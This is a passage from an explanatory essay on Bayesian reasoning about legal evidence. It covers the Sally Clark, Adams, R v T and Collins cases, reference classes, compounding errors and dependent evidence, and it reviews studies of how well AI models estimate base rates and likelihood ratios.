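| One SIDS death against one murder | 17 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Second SIDS death after a first | about 1 in 240 | about 1 in 1,450 |
| Second murder after a first | 1 in 128 | 1 in 10 |
| Double SIDS against double murder | 9 to 1 | 1 to 25 |

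(Hill's other figures imply the value of 1 in 240.) The first row differs because Sesardic assumed that 10% of deaths recorded as SIDS were murders. Recorded SIDS deaths are so much more common than recorded murders that this assumption more than doubles the murder rate. The second row differs because he assumed that SIDS deaths are independent. If a first death raises the risk of a second fourfold, his odds in favour of murder fall from 25 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1.

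The third row makes the most difference and is supported by the least data. Sesardic took the 1 in 10 figure from Joyce's *Beyond reasonable doubt* (2002). Joyce had chosen it as a probable overestimate of how often murder is repeated, combined it with a much higher rate of repeated SIDS, and still found innocence more than two-thirds probable.

Actual counts support Hill. Newswise reports that the follow-up used by Campbell and colleagues included 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two with probable double murders, a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of SIDS. For the odds to be 25 to 1 for murder, about 17 of those 18 families would have to be cases of undetected double murder. Sesardic objects that some families opted out of the study and that investigators classified some suspicious deaths as SIDS. These problems could well lower the 9 to 1 ratio, but it's hard to see them reversing it so completely.

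His point about the medical evidence is stronger. Joyce's calculation counts only the babies' deaths as evidence, but the jury had also heard about a possible rib fracture, bleeding around the spine and other apparent injuries. These belong in the likelihood ratios, and strong enough evidence of injury could outweigh odds of 9 to 1.

### Why the court quashed the convictions

The main reason was undisclosed medical evidence, not the statistics. Tests on samples from Harry had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in the fluid around his brain and spine, which is normally sterile, along with cells that suggested inflammation. Williams had these results long before the trial but told none of the other experts or the lawyers. When the jury asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams went back into the witness box and didn't mention the abnormal findings.

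At the second appeal, in January 2003, one expert testified that the infection had most likely killed Harry, and a prosecution expert disagreed. The Court of Appeal found them equally impressive but didn't have to choose between them, because a jury that had heard about the infection might have acquitted. The evidence about Christopher couldn't support a murder conviction by itself, so the court overturned both verdicts.

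The judges heard only brief argument about the statistics. They said the 1 in 73 million figure should never have gone before the jury in the way it did, and that it would "in all probability" have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal. They also noted that if the figure were right, there would be little point in the programme that supports parents after a cot death, which Clark had taken part in. In 2000, an earlier appeal court had accepted the argument about the prosecutor's fallacy but upheld the convictions because it thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming. Clark spent more than three years in prison and died of alcohol poisoning in 2007.

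Hill, Joyce and Sesardic all weighed SIDS against murder. They left out bacterial infection, the explanation that freed Sally Clark. Most of the doctors at the trial had already agreed that Harry's death wasn't a true SIDS case.

### Which base rate?

Harry Clark belonged to many classes of babies. The SIDS risk was 1 in 1,300 for babies in general, 1 in 8,543 for babies in families with none of the three risk factors, and about 1 in 679 for babies whose family had already lost a child to SIDS. He was also a boy, and Joyce notes that boys make up nearly two-thirds of cot deaths. Choosing among these classes is called the reference class problem, and statistics has no general rule for solving it. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases to count, and the narrowest contains only the case in dispute.

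The rates for both hypotheses should come from the same reference class. Dividing the SIDS rate for low-risk families, 1 in 8,543, by the general homicide rate, 1 in 21,700, makes SIDS only 2.5 times as probable as murder, compared with 17 times when both rates are general. Mixing the classes is unfair to Clark because, as Joyce points out, families like hers also have a lower risk of murder. Sesardic couldn't find a reliable homicide rate for such families, so he used general rates for both.

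Even a simple count can be wrong. The statistician Philip Dawid used a figure of seven infant homicides in England and Wales in 1997, but the police had recorded 33. Dawid's source listed another 17 deaths as undetermined, and most deaths in that category later turn out to be homicides.

Courts exclude some reference classes however predictive they are. American prosecutors generally can't use a defendant's past convictions just to show that he is the sort of person who commits crimes. In Buck v. Davis (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled for a death row prisoner whose own lawyer had presented testimony from a psychologist linking being black with a higher risk of future violence.

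The argument for using every informative base rate is that it makes estimates more accurate on average. An analyst who leaves one out still has to start from some other rate, often without saying so, so the omission isn't neutral. Base rates can also protect the accused. The rarity of double murder was Clark's best answer to the 1 in 73 million figure, and a court that refused to hear any base rates would have excluded that evidence.

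However, a base rate may reflect where the police looked for crime more than where crime happened. Even a correct rate can be unfair to use. Suppose 1 in 100 residents of one housing estate commit burglaries and 1 in 500 residents of another do. The evidence against a resident of the first estate needs a likelihood ratio only about a fifth as large to reach the same probability of guilt. Honest people there would face more false accusations because of their neighbours' behaviour, which they can't control.

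The fairness argument is strongest where the number leads directly to punishment, and weaker as a reason for an AI adviser to silently omit a rate from an estimate. The adviser could give the result with and without the contested rate, and name the reference class and the source of the figure. Campbell and colleagues' claim that statistics are no help in an individual case seems too strong, but the reader needs to know whether the starting odds were 17 to 1 or 2.5 to 1.

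### What AI models do with base rates

An AI adviser often has to supply base rates from memory. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models do this. Nine were reasoning models, run at low, medium and high effort where possible, and two were older-style models included for comparison. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. The 400 questions came from four datasets on personality traits, Americans' health, health in different countries, and jobs and salaries. Most of the answers were statistics that the researchers had calculated from raw data, so a model couldn't just recall a published number. For each question, the model gave an estimate and a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

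The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. Larger models did better. The typical error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning didn't consistently help, although GPT-5.2 improved between low and medium effort. In a small additional test, letting models search the web made the estimates worse overall. Some of the misses may be due to vague questions, such as one that asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without defining "extremely high".

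The errors on the American health questions were more systematic. The median estimate was 18% and the median true value was 40.3%, so the models were treating common conditions as if they were rare. An adviser that used 18% as its prior when the truth was 40.3% would start with odds about a third of what they should be. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, it would give 52% instead of 77%.

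Hobor and colleagues mostly corrected the ranges by using 30% of the questions to measure how much too narrow each model's ranges were, then widening the ranges for the rest. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The method works when there are plenty of similar questions with known answers. It could help with estimating the rate of infant deaths in England, but much less with the probability that a particular mother is a murderer.

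Models can also use a base rate themselves but object when someone else does. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (September 2026), Vitali and Banaji compared answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with those of people in an earlier experiment. They tested versions from August 2024 and February 2025, so the results may not apply to newer models.

In the first task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the probability that the man is the doctor, is told that one of them has performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, and the researchers use these to calculate what its second estimate should have been. Each model did the task 420 times. The median first estimate that the man was the doctor was about 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o,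 so both used gender as a base rate. Like people, both then updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires.

In a later experiment, each model did a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant 840 times, and then rated a statement by "Person X". Person X had heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. On scales from 1 to 7 for how intelligent, accurate, fair and just the statement was, people's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy, because the models condemned someone for the kind of reasoning they had just used.

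The charge is doubtful for the models. In at least 99% of the hospital trials, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be a doctor, and Person X would be wrong to think that gender still mattered. People accepted that some nurses perform surgery, so the charge fits them better.

The zeros are a bigger worry for an AI adviser than the hypocrisy. A likelihood of exactly zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the base rate has no effect, whether it was 67% or 1 in 73 million. The models also applied their zeros inconsistently. When Vitali and Banaji asked for the likelihoods first, Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 trials, but when they asked for the likelihoods last, its median posterior was 95%.

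## How the strength of each piece of evidence is estimated

The models' estimate that 0% of nurses perform surgery is easy to check against hospital records. But nobody keeps records of how often a guilty man's former girlfriend gives him an alibi, so a likelihood ratio for that alibi has to come mostly from somebody's judgement.

### Ratios measured from data

DNA is the standard example of a measured ratio. If the suspect left a bloodstain, the probability that his profile matches it is close to 1. If an unrelated person left it, the probability of a match is the frequency $p$ of that profile in the population, so the ratio is about $1/p$. When a stain mixes several people's DNA, experts calculate the ratio with specialised software. *From understanding to justifying* reports that this software is now widely accepted, but that most forensic fields lack a statistical model that is both explainable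 and suitable for producing ratios.

Even DNA ratios involve some judgement. To estimate that a profile occurs once in 20 million people, scientists measure how common each part of the profile is in a much smaller sample and multiply the frequencies, assuming that the parts are independent.

Someone also has to choose the population used to estimate how common a DNA profile is. The right choice can depend on the defence, so the same blood can have two different likelihood ratios. *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008) describes a 1992 murder in Hamilton, New Zealand. A witness saw a man of Maori appearance running away, and police arrested a Maori man whom the witness identified. If the man admits that he ran away but says that someone else was the killer, nothing is known about the killer's ethnicity, and the frequency of the DNA profile should come from the whole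 New Zealand population. If he says that the witness mistook him for the runner, the killer was probably still Maori, and the frequency should come from the Maori population.

### Describing the evidence in the same detail

The two probabilities in a ratio must be of the same observation. Suppose a burglary took place at 10:30 pm and the suspect's phone was off from 9:42 to 11:17. An analyst might mistakenly divide the probability that a burglar switches their phone off at some point in the evening, say 60%, by the probability that an innocent person's phone is off for exactly those 95 minutes, say 1 in 50,000. The resulting ratio of 30,000 is meaningless, because a burglar's phone is also very unlikely to be off for exactly those minutes.

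If the loose description has a probability of 60% for burglars and 20% for innocent people (both figures are invented), the ratio is 3. Adding the exact minutes makes both probabilities tiny. But if the minutes don't help distinguish burglars from innocent people, both probabilities shrink by the same factor and the ratio is still 3.

Some details carry information. Suppose that, among people whose phones were off at some point, the gap covers the time of the burglary for 90% of burglars and 30% of innocent people. Including this detail raises the ratio from $0.6/0.2 = 3$ to $(0.6 \times 0.9)/(0.2 \times 0.3) = 9$. Both ratios are correct for their descriptions, but the fuller description uses more of the evidence. A person or an AI model that estimates the two probabilities separately can easily miss a mismatch between the descriptions. Using exactly the same sentence in both questions would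 prevent most of these errors.

### R v Adams

Denis Adams was tried for rape in London in January 1995. His DNA matched semen from the victim, and the prosecution put the probability of a match with an unrelated man at 1 in 200 million. The defence said 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million could be more appropriate.

Adams lived locally, but everything else pointed towards innocence. The victim had described a man aged 20 to 25, according to the Open University. Adams was 37, and she thought he looked 40 to 42. She didn't pick him out at an identity parade and said he didn't resemble her attacker. His girlfriend at the time said he had spent the night with her, and the prosecution didn't challenge her evidence.

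*Probable cause?* (Balding, 1997) explains that the defence worried the DNA figure would overwhelm all this. The defence called the statistician Peter Donnelly to show the jury how to combine the evidence using Bayes' theorem. Aitken and Taroni give the illustrative figures. The prior odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt, roughly the number of men in the area. The failed identification had a probability of 0.1 if Adams was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, a ratio of 1/9. The alibi had probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, a ratio of 1/2. The table combines these with each of the three DNA figures.

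| DNA match probability | Odds of guilt after the DNA | After the failed identification | After the alibi | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 1,000 to 1 | 111 to 1 | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

The strength of the DNA evidence was disputed even though it had been measured. The highest and lowest DNA figures differ by a factor of 100, while the failed identification and the alibi together change the odds by a factor of 18. The figure of 1 in 200 million also did not account for the possibility that the attacker was a close relative of Adams. He had a half-brother in his twenties, whose DNA nobody tested.

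The jury convicted Adams. In April 1996 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because the judge hadn't told the jurors how to weigh the evidence if they didn't want to use the theorem. For the retrial, statisticians from both sides jointly produced a questionnaire. It asked jurors, for example, how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he wasn't. Jurors could write their own numbers in boxes and use court-issued calculators to work out the final odds from a formula. The second jury also convicted. Its members may have used the theorem, since anyone who accepted the prosecution's DNA figure could have followed the formula to a probability of about 98%.

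The Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal in 1997, calling this use of Bayes' theorem "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". It ruled that experts shouldn't encourage jurors to put numbers on non-scientific evidence unless the case has special features. The court had given its main reasons in the 1996 judgment, *Regina v Adams*. It said that weighing evidence is the jury's job, and that jurors do it with common sense and knowledge of the world. It also said that jurors who broadly agreed about how strong an item was might still choose different percentages, and that an average of those percentages would represent nobody's view.

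The point about percentages is a good one, because two jurors might both think it very unlikely that the victim would fail to recognise a guilty man and still choose different numbers. One might put the probability of that failure at 0.1 if the man is guilty and 0.9 if he is innocent, while the other chooses 0.02 and 0.8. With the 1 in 20 million figure, the first gets an 85% probability of guilt and the second gets 56%. But jurors who avoid numbers still have to weigh an alibi against odds in the millions, and Balding notes that few critics of the theorem have a good alternative.

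### Finkelstein and Fairley against Tribe

By then, people had been arguing for 25 years about whether to put numbers on such evidence. In 1970 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley published what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one of the first systematic analyses of Bayes' theorem for evaluating evidence at trial. In their example, police find a woman's body in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and he had hit her on other occasions. A palm print on the knife used to kill her resembles his, and at most one person in a thousand has such a print.

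Finkelstein and Fairley proposed that each juror form a probability of guilt from the other evidence, and that an expert then explain how much the print should change it. A juror who starts at 25% would end at 99.7%. Their method uses one number for all the soft evidence, whereas the Adams questionnaire asked for numbers for each item.

Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, replied in 1971 that any technique of this sort would do more harm than good. He accepted the mathematics and worked through an example in which a suspect's flight from town raises a juror's probability of guilt from two-thirds to four-fifths, but he worried about its effect on jurors. LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) quotes his warning that the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers tends to "dwarf" other evidence.

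The palm print shows how this could happen. The figure of one in a thousand applies to a stranger's print, but a boyfriend might have handled the knife while cooking. If there is a 10% chance that he did, the probability of finding a matching print when he is innocent is about 0.1, not 0.001. The ratio falls from 1,000 to about 10, and the juror who started at 25% ends at 77% instead of 99.7%. The 10% is a guess, and it matters far more than the measured figure, but a jury impressed by the expert would be likely to overlook it.

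According to Thompson and Schumann (1987), Tribe thought that statistical evidence might influence jurors too much, whereas Finkelstein and Fairley thought that jurors were likely to make too little use of it.

Adams complicates Tribe's position because the defence shared his concern that numbers would dwarf everything else, and for that reason wanted numbers for the alibi and the failed identification. In 1971, Tribe could hope to keep most numbers out of the courtroom. Once DNA evidence came with a figure, the remaining choice was whether to give the other evidence figures too.

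The mathematician Ronald Meester, who testified for Lucia de Berk's defence, still opposes putting numbers on evidence in most cases. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court* (2019), he criticises an analysis of a Dutch killing in which the scholar Christian Dahlman judged a bundle of evidence to be five times as likely if the defendant was guilty as if the defendant was innocent. "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" Meester asks. He reports that Dutch courts had dismissed Bayesian analyses of whole cases at least five times in a few years. He uses Bayesian reasoning in his own casework to keep the logic sound, but uses numbers only when they have a proper foundation.

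His question is fair, but the numbers can still be useful, because an analyst can give a range instead of a single ratio. In the Adams case, suppose the ratio for the failed identification is between 1/3 and 1/40, and the ratio for the alibi is between 1 and 1/4. With the 1 in 20 million figure, the probability of guilt is then between 38% and 97%. This range is more informative than 85% alone, because it shows that the verdict depends on how one judges the failed identification and the alibi.

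The theoretical dispute continues too. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) discusses a rival theory of legal proof, in which judges and jurors compare competing explanations instead of calculating probabilities.

### R v T and the shoeprint

In R v T (2010), the Court of Appeal considered the numbers that experts themselves use. A jury had convicted T of murder partly because of shoe marks at the scene. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) explain in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* how the prosecution's expert evaluated the marks. He assumed that T's Nike trainers would certainly leave the sole pattern found at the scene. That pattern was on 20% of the shoes his laboratories had examined between 2005 and 2007, so its ratio was 5. He thought about half of such trainers would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Multiplying these by the ratios for size and damage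 gave about 100.

The jury never heard these numbers. The expert used a standard scale on which ratios from 10 to 100 count as "moderate support", so he reported "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's trainers had made the marks. The law professor David Kaye, in *if shoe fits you must not calculate it* (2012), quotes the expert's explanation that the calculation was meant to confirm an opinion based mostly on experience.

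The jury did hear different figures. Under cross-examination, the expert said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole between 1996 and 2006, and that people in the UK had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Those figures imply that about 1 pair in 380 had the pattern, rather than 1 in 5, although the periods don't match and the figures left out counterfeits and one large chain of shops. Replacing the 5 with 380 would raise the total ratio from about 100 to about 7,600.

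The laboratory figure is probably the better of the two, though neither was collected to answer this question. If T's shoes didn't leave the marks, the shoes of someone else at a crime scene did, and the shoes that police send to a laboratory are more like that person's than a sample of all shoes sold nationwide would be.

The court allowed T's appeal. It said experts must set out how they reach their conclusions, and that the data on shoes were too uncertain for a formula. In a passage quoted by StatsChat (2011), the judges doubted that an opinion could be "robust" when the data "could produce such different results". They ruled out likelihood ratios for footwear and said experts should use them only for DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. An examiner could say a shoe "could have made" a mark. According to the case summary *T, Regina v*, an examiner who went further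 had to call the view subjective and avoid the word "scientific".

Forensic statisticians were dismayed, and many signed a position statement, which Berger, Buckleton, Champod and colleagues expanded in *Evidence evaluation* (2011). Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for openness but attacked the rest. They pointed out that "could have made" is true of every other shoe that fits the mark, and that jurors may hear it as "probably made". They compared this to the conviction of Barry George for murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. A particle of firearm residue in his pocket turned out to be equally likely whether or not he had fired the gun, a ratio of 1, but the jury had probably thought that it counted against him.

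They also argue that separate ratios for pattern, size, wear and damage are easier to check than an overall opinion, and that a second expert had checked them in T's case. I think the statisticians have the stronger argument. The court complained that the jury couldn't see the reasoning, but that is a reason to disclose the ratios, and banning them makes the reasoning harder to see.

English practice has moved towards the statisticians' view. In a 2013 judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that experts need reliable statistics before they can give an evaluative opinion. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, now says that evaluative conclusions should typically be likelihood ratios, in numbers or words.

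### Testing an expert's judgement

Researchers can measure how strong a judgement is as evidence, even without data on the thing being judged. They give experts many cases with known answers and compare how often the experts reach a given conclusion when it is true and when it is false.

*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) estimates the strength of the evidence when forensic examiners compare photographs of faces. In one dataset, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale. The researchers fitted a curve to the spread of answers for each pair, then calculated how much more typical those answers were of photographs of the same person than of different people. The highest ratio was about 27, but on some scales examiners use, "strong support" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000.

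A simple count from the same data gives a similar result. Examiners chose "strong support" for the same person in 158 of 684 judgements (23%) when the photographs did show the same person, and in 4 of 456 (0.9%) when they didn't, a ratio of about 26. The ratio rests on only four errors, so one more would lower it to 21 and one fewer would raise it to 35. The organisers had also picked pairs partly for their difficulty, so the ratio could be higher for clear photographs. Even allowing for this, 26 is far below 1,000. An earlier study of firearms examiners, *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, also found signs that their wording overstates the evidence.

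### How errors build up

An error in one ratio may be tolerable, but an analysis of a contested dispute can easily multiply ten ratios together. Suppose each is wrong by a factor of 2, which is modest compared with the gap between 5 and 380 in R v T. If all ten errors are in the same direction, the combined result is wrong by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

If the errors are random, some cancel. The typical size of the total (its standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of items:

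$$2^{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2^{3.16} \approx 9$$

If the true odds are even, an error by a factor of 9 moves the result from 50% to 90% or 10%, and an error by a factor of 1,024 moves it to 99.9% or 0.1%. In the random case, 9 is only the typical error, and about a third of the time the ten errors combine to a factor of at least 16.

Real errors are unlikely to be completely random, because the same person or model usually estimates all the ratios. An analyst who keeps forgetting innocent explanations will underestimate the probability of each item if the suspect is innocent, and every such mistake favours guilt. The errors don't have to be identical for this to matter. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the typical total error for $n$ items is

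$$2^{\sqrt{n\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}}$$

If ten likelihood ratios are each typically off by a factor of two, and their errors have a correlation of only 0.3, their product is typically off by a factor of about 68. Splitting the evidence into more items can increase the total error. With 40 such ratios, the product is typically off by a factor of about 80 even if the errors are independent.

How far to trust the result depends more on whether the errors could share a cause, and whether a single extreme likelihood ratio dominates the total, than on the number of items of evidence. Some analysts cap extreme ratios to allow for model error.

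### What an AI model has to go on

An AI model can't look up how likely a guilty man is to produce an alibi like Adams's, so it estimates the probability from its training data and the details in the user's question. The training data may include studies of related questions, such as how often witnesses fail to identify the right person. It also includes many accounts of crimes and trials in news reports, judgments and novels, but these are a biased sample because people write more about surprising cases than ordinary ones. Usually nobody can tell how much each source contributed to the estimate.

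Such numbers can still be informative. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) had models estimate the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain events depend on each other. Combining the models' estimates with data gave better results than using the data alone. This is encouraging for recurring relationships, but in a one-off dispute there are often no data to correct the model's guess.

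The ANCHOR system of Qiu and colleagues smooths the probabilities that its AI model gives, so that a zero doesn't produce an infinite ratio. But the value that replaces the zero can matter a lot. Raising it to 1% limits the ratio to 100, while raising it to 0.01% allows a ratio of up to 10,000.

*BALAR* (2026) describes a system that sets its starting probabilities for murder puzzles without asking the model for numbers. It prompts the model to act as an experienced detective and label each possibility "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely". These labels may be closer to the level of precision the model can support, but someone still has to turn them into numbers, and "unlikely" could mean 20% or 0.1%.

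### Tests of the ratios that AI models state

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment comparing the likelihood ratios that AI models and experts assign to real legal or forensic evidence. The existing tests each cover part of the question.

The closest experiment is Vitali and Banaji's, about a pilot and a flight attendant. The evidence was that one of them had communicated with air traffic control. As with the nurses, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly gave flight attendants a probability of zero of having done so, which made between 91% and 100% of their ratios infinite, depending on the model and the target's gender. About 24% of people's ratios were infinite, and the rest had medians of 9 for male targets and 4 for female ones. The models were consistent from run to run, but the answer they mostly repeated was an infinite ratio, which no evidence could justify.

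*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much models' stated probabilities vary, using four datasets unrelated to criminal evidence. When researchers repeated the same prompt, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Telling the model that a different scoring rule would apply changed its answers by about 0.12 on average, from 0.07 for a GPT model at high reasoning effort to 0.22 for a Llama model.

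A variation of 0.10 in the probabilities can have a large effect on their ratio. If the two alibi probabilities in the Adams case, 0.25 and 0.5, each moved by 0.10, the ratio could be anything from 0.25 to 0.875, so the alibi could divide the odds of guilt by four or barely change them. The problem is worse for rare events, where an estimate of 0.02 that can move by 0.10 leaves the ratio almost unknown. Averaging many runs would reduce this random variation, but not an error that the model makes every time.

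Other experiments collect verdicts or grades. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used models as simulated jurors in controversial criminal cases and found that their early impressions tended to stick, as people's do. In a study summarised in NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts*, models read a firearms examiner's testimony and gave verdicts, probabilities of guilt and credibility ratings, 5,600 times in all. Models with added forensic knowledge were more critical of the testimony. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, two forensic experts graded the reasoning of four models and concluded that the models could help people infer causes of death. A model could do well in all of these experiments and still misjudge the strength of a piece of evidence, for example by giving a ratio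 of 500 where 5 was right.

The method that Aggadi and colleagues used on face examiners would also work on AI models. Researchers could give a model hundreds of shoe marks or photographs with known sources and count how often its ratio is above 100 for real matches and for false ones. If those rates are 23% and 0.9%, an answer above 100 from that model should be treated as a ratio of about 26. Testing alibis this way would require many cases in which the truth later came out, and those are unlikely to be typical of the cases that stay in dispute.

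## When pieces of evidence are not independent

Even if every likelihood ratio is accurate, multiplying them can give a badly wrong total. Multiplication is correct only when the items are conditionally independent under both hypotheses. (Two honest witnesses usually agree because both saw what happened, and that sort of agreement causes no trouble.)

When the condition fails, the second item has to be judged in the light of the first:

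$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H')} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid H')} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H')}$$

The ratio for each later item is conditional on all the items before it. This formula always holds, and it reduces to multiplying the separate ratios when $E_1$ does not change the last fraction.

### One report or two

Two websites report a chemical leak at a factory. Each report has a probability of 0.8 if the leak happened and 0.08 if it didn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the sites work independently, the two reports together favour a leak by 100 to 1.

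Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second site copied the first, whether or not the story was true. Given the first report, the probability of the second is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ if the leak happened and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.54$ if it didn't. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.54, or about 1.67, and the two reports together favour a leak by only about 17 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 50, the probability of a leak is 25% instead of 67%.

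Even a 10% chance that the second site copied the first lowers the combined ratio from 100 to about 48. If the chance is 50%, the second report's ratio can't exceed 2, however careful the site's own reporting is, because a false story still has at least a 50% chance of appearing there. If copying is certain, the ratio is 1 and the second report adds nothing. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) proves that Bayes' rule is the only updating rule under which redundant information leaves a belief unchanged.

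Dependence can also make evidence stronger. Suppose the second site is a rival that tries to debunk the first site's stories, and would repeat a false one only 2% of the time. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.02, or 40, and the total is 400 to 1.

### People v. Collins

On 18 June 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley in Los Angeles and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. John Bass, who was watering his lawn at the end of the alley, saw a white woman with a dark blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who roughly fitted the description and had a yellow Lincoln with a white top.

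The identifications were weak. Brooks couldn't identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. Bass identified Malcolm at the trial but had been unsure at a police line-up, when Malcolm had no beard. Other evidence included $35 in traffic fines that Malcolm paid the day after the robbery, when the couple had very little money.

The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) describes how the prosecutor tried to fill the gap. He called a college mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their probabilities. The instructor said he couldn't give a probability for a car being yellow, so the prosecutor supplied the figures himself:

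| Trait | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and said the real chance was more like 1 in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction by six votes to one.

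The judges found no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the traits were independent. They pointed out that most men with beards also have moustaches. If 90% of them do, the frequency of having both is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ instead of $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, and the 1 in 12 million becomes 1 in 3.3 million. The prosecutor may also have counted race twice. If his 1 in 10 was the share of all men who are both Black and bearded, it partly overlaps with his 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple.

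Better multiplication wouldn't have rescued his conclusion, which was that there was only a 1 in 12 million chance that the Collinses were innocent. The court's appendix accepts his figure for the sake of argument and asks how probable it is that a second couple also matched. Suppose 12 million couples could have been near the alley. On average, one of them matches. The probability of no match is about 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. The witnesses saw a matching couple, so the first possibility is out, and the probability of a second couple is

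$$\frac{0.264}{0.632} \approx 0.418$$

The court put the probability that another such couple existed at about 41%, which is not the probability that the Collinses were innocent. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption of 12 million couples, and the court admitted that nobody could determine the real number. With 3 million couples, the probability would be about 12%.

By Bayes' theorem, a sound 1 in 12 million figure would have made the Collinses 50% likely to be the robbers, before any other evidence, if there were 12 million possible couples, and 80% likely if there were 3 million. That would have been useful evidence, but far from proof. These probabilities also assume that the witnesses described the robbers correctly, and the court noted that the driver might have worn a false beard.

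Multiplying probabilities is reasonable when there is good evidence of independence. In *People v. Soto* (1999), the Supreme Court of California allowed it for DNA profiles because population geneticists generally accept it for that use. Squaring the SIDS rate in the Clark case had no such support, and it is unclear whether multiplying the odds in the debate about the origin of COVID-19 does.

### Bayesian networks

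The chain formula gets hard to use when many items depend on each other. A Bayesian network records these dependencies in a diagram. Each uncertain fact is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. A shared cause is a single node with arrows to several pieces of evidence.

Suppose two witnesses pick the same man from an identity parade. If he is guilty, each has an 80% chance of picking him. If he is innocent, each has a 5% chance, unless a newspaper had already printed his photograph, in which case it is 60%. The probability that a newspaper had done so is 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

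Suppose two witnesses identify the same man, and there is a 20% chance that they had seen his photograph in a newspaper. If he is innocent, each witness has a 60% chance of picking him after seeing the photograph and a 5% chance otherwise, so the overall probability is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16$. If he is guilty, the probability is 0.8, so one identification has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying the ratios for two identifications would give 25, but that overstates the evidence because the same photograph could have misled both witnesses. If the man is innocent, the first identification raises the probability that they saw the photograph from 20% to 75%, which raises the chance of the second witness picking him from 16% to 46%. The second identification therefore has a ratio of only about 1.7, and the two together have a ratio of about 8.6.

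The network also shows that it is worth investigating whether a newspaper printed the photograph. The two identifications favour guilt by 256 to 1 if none did, but by less than 2 to 1 if one did.

Modelling this dependence requires more probabilities. Each identification needed two before and now needs four, and the photograph needs one of its own. In general, a yes-or-no node with $k$ yes-or-no causes needs $2^k$ probabilities. A yes-or-no hypothesis with ten yes-or-no items of evidence requires 21 probabilities if the items are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, 42 if all ten share one other yes-or-no cause, and $2^{11} - 1 = 2{,}047$ if anything can depend on anything.

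Nobody can sensibly elicit 2,047 probabilities from an expert or an AI model, and each extra number is another guess that can be wrong. In practice, the analyst draws arrows only where the dependence looks strong. That seems right, as long as readers understand that leaving out an arrow is a claim of independence. Sometimes including a dependence adds very few numbers. The copied report needed only one more, the 50% chance of copying.

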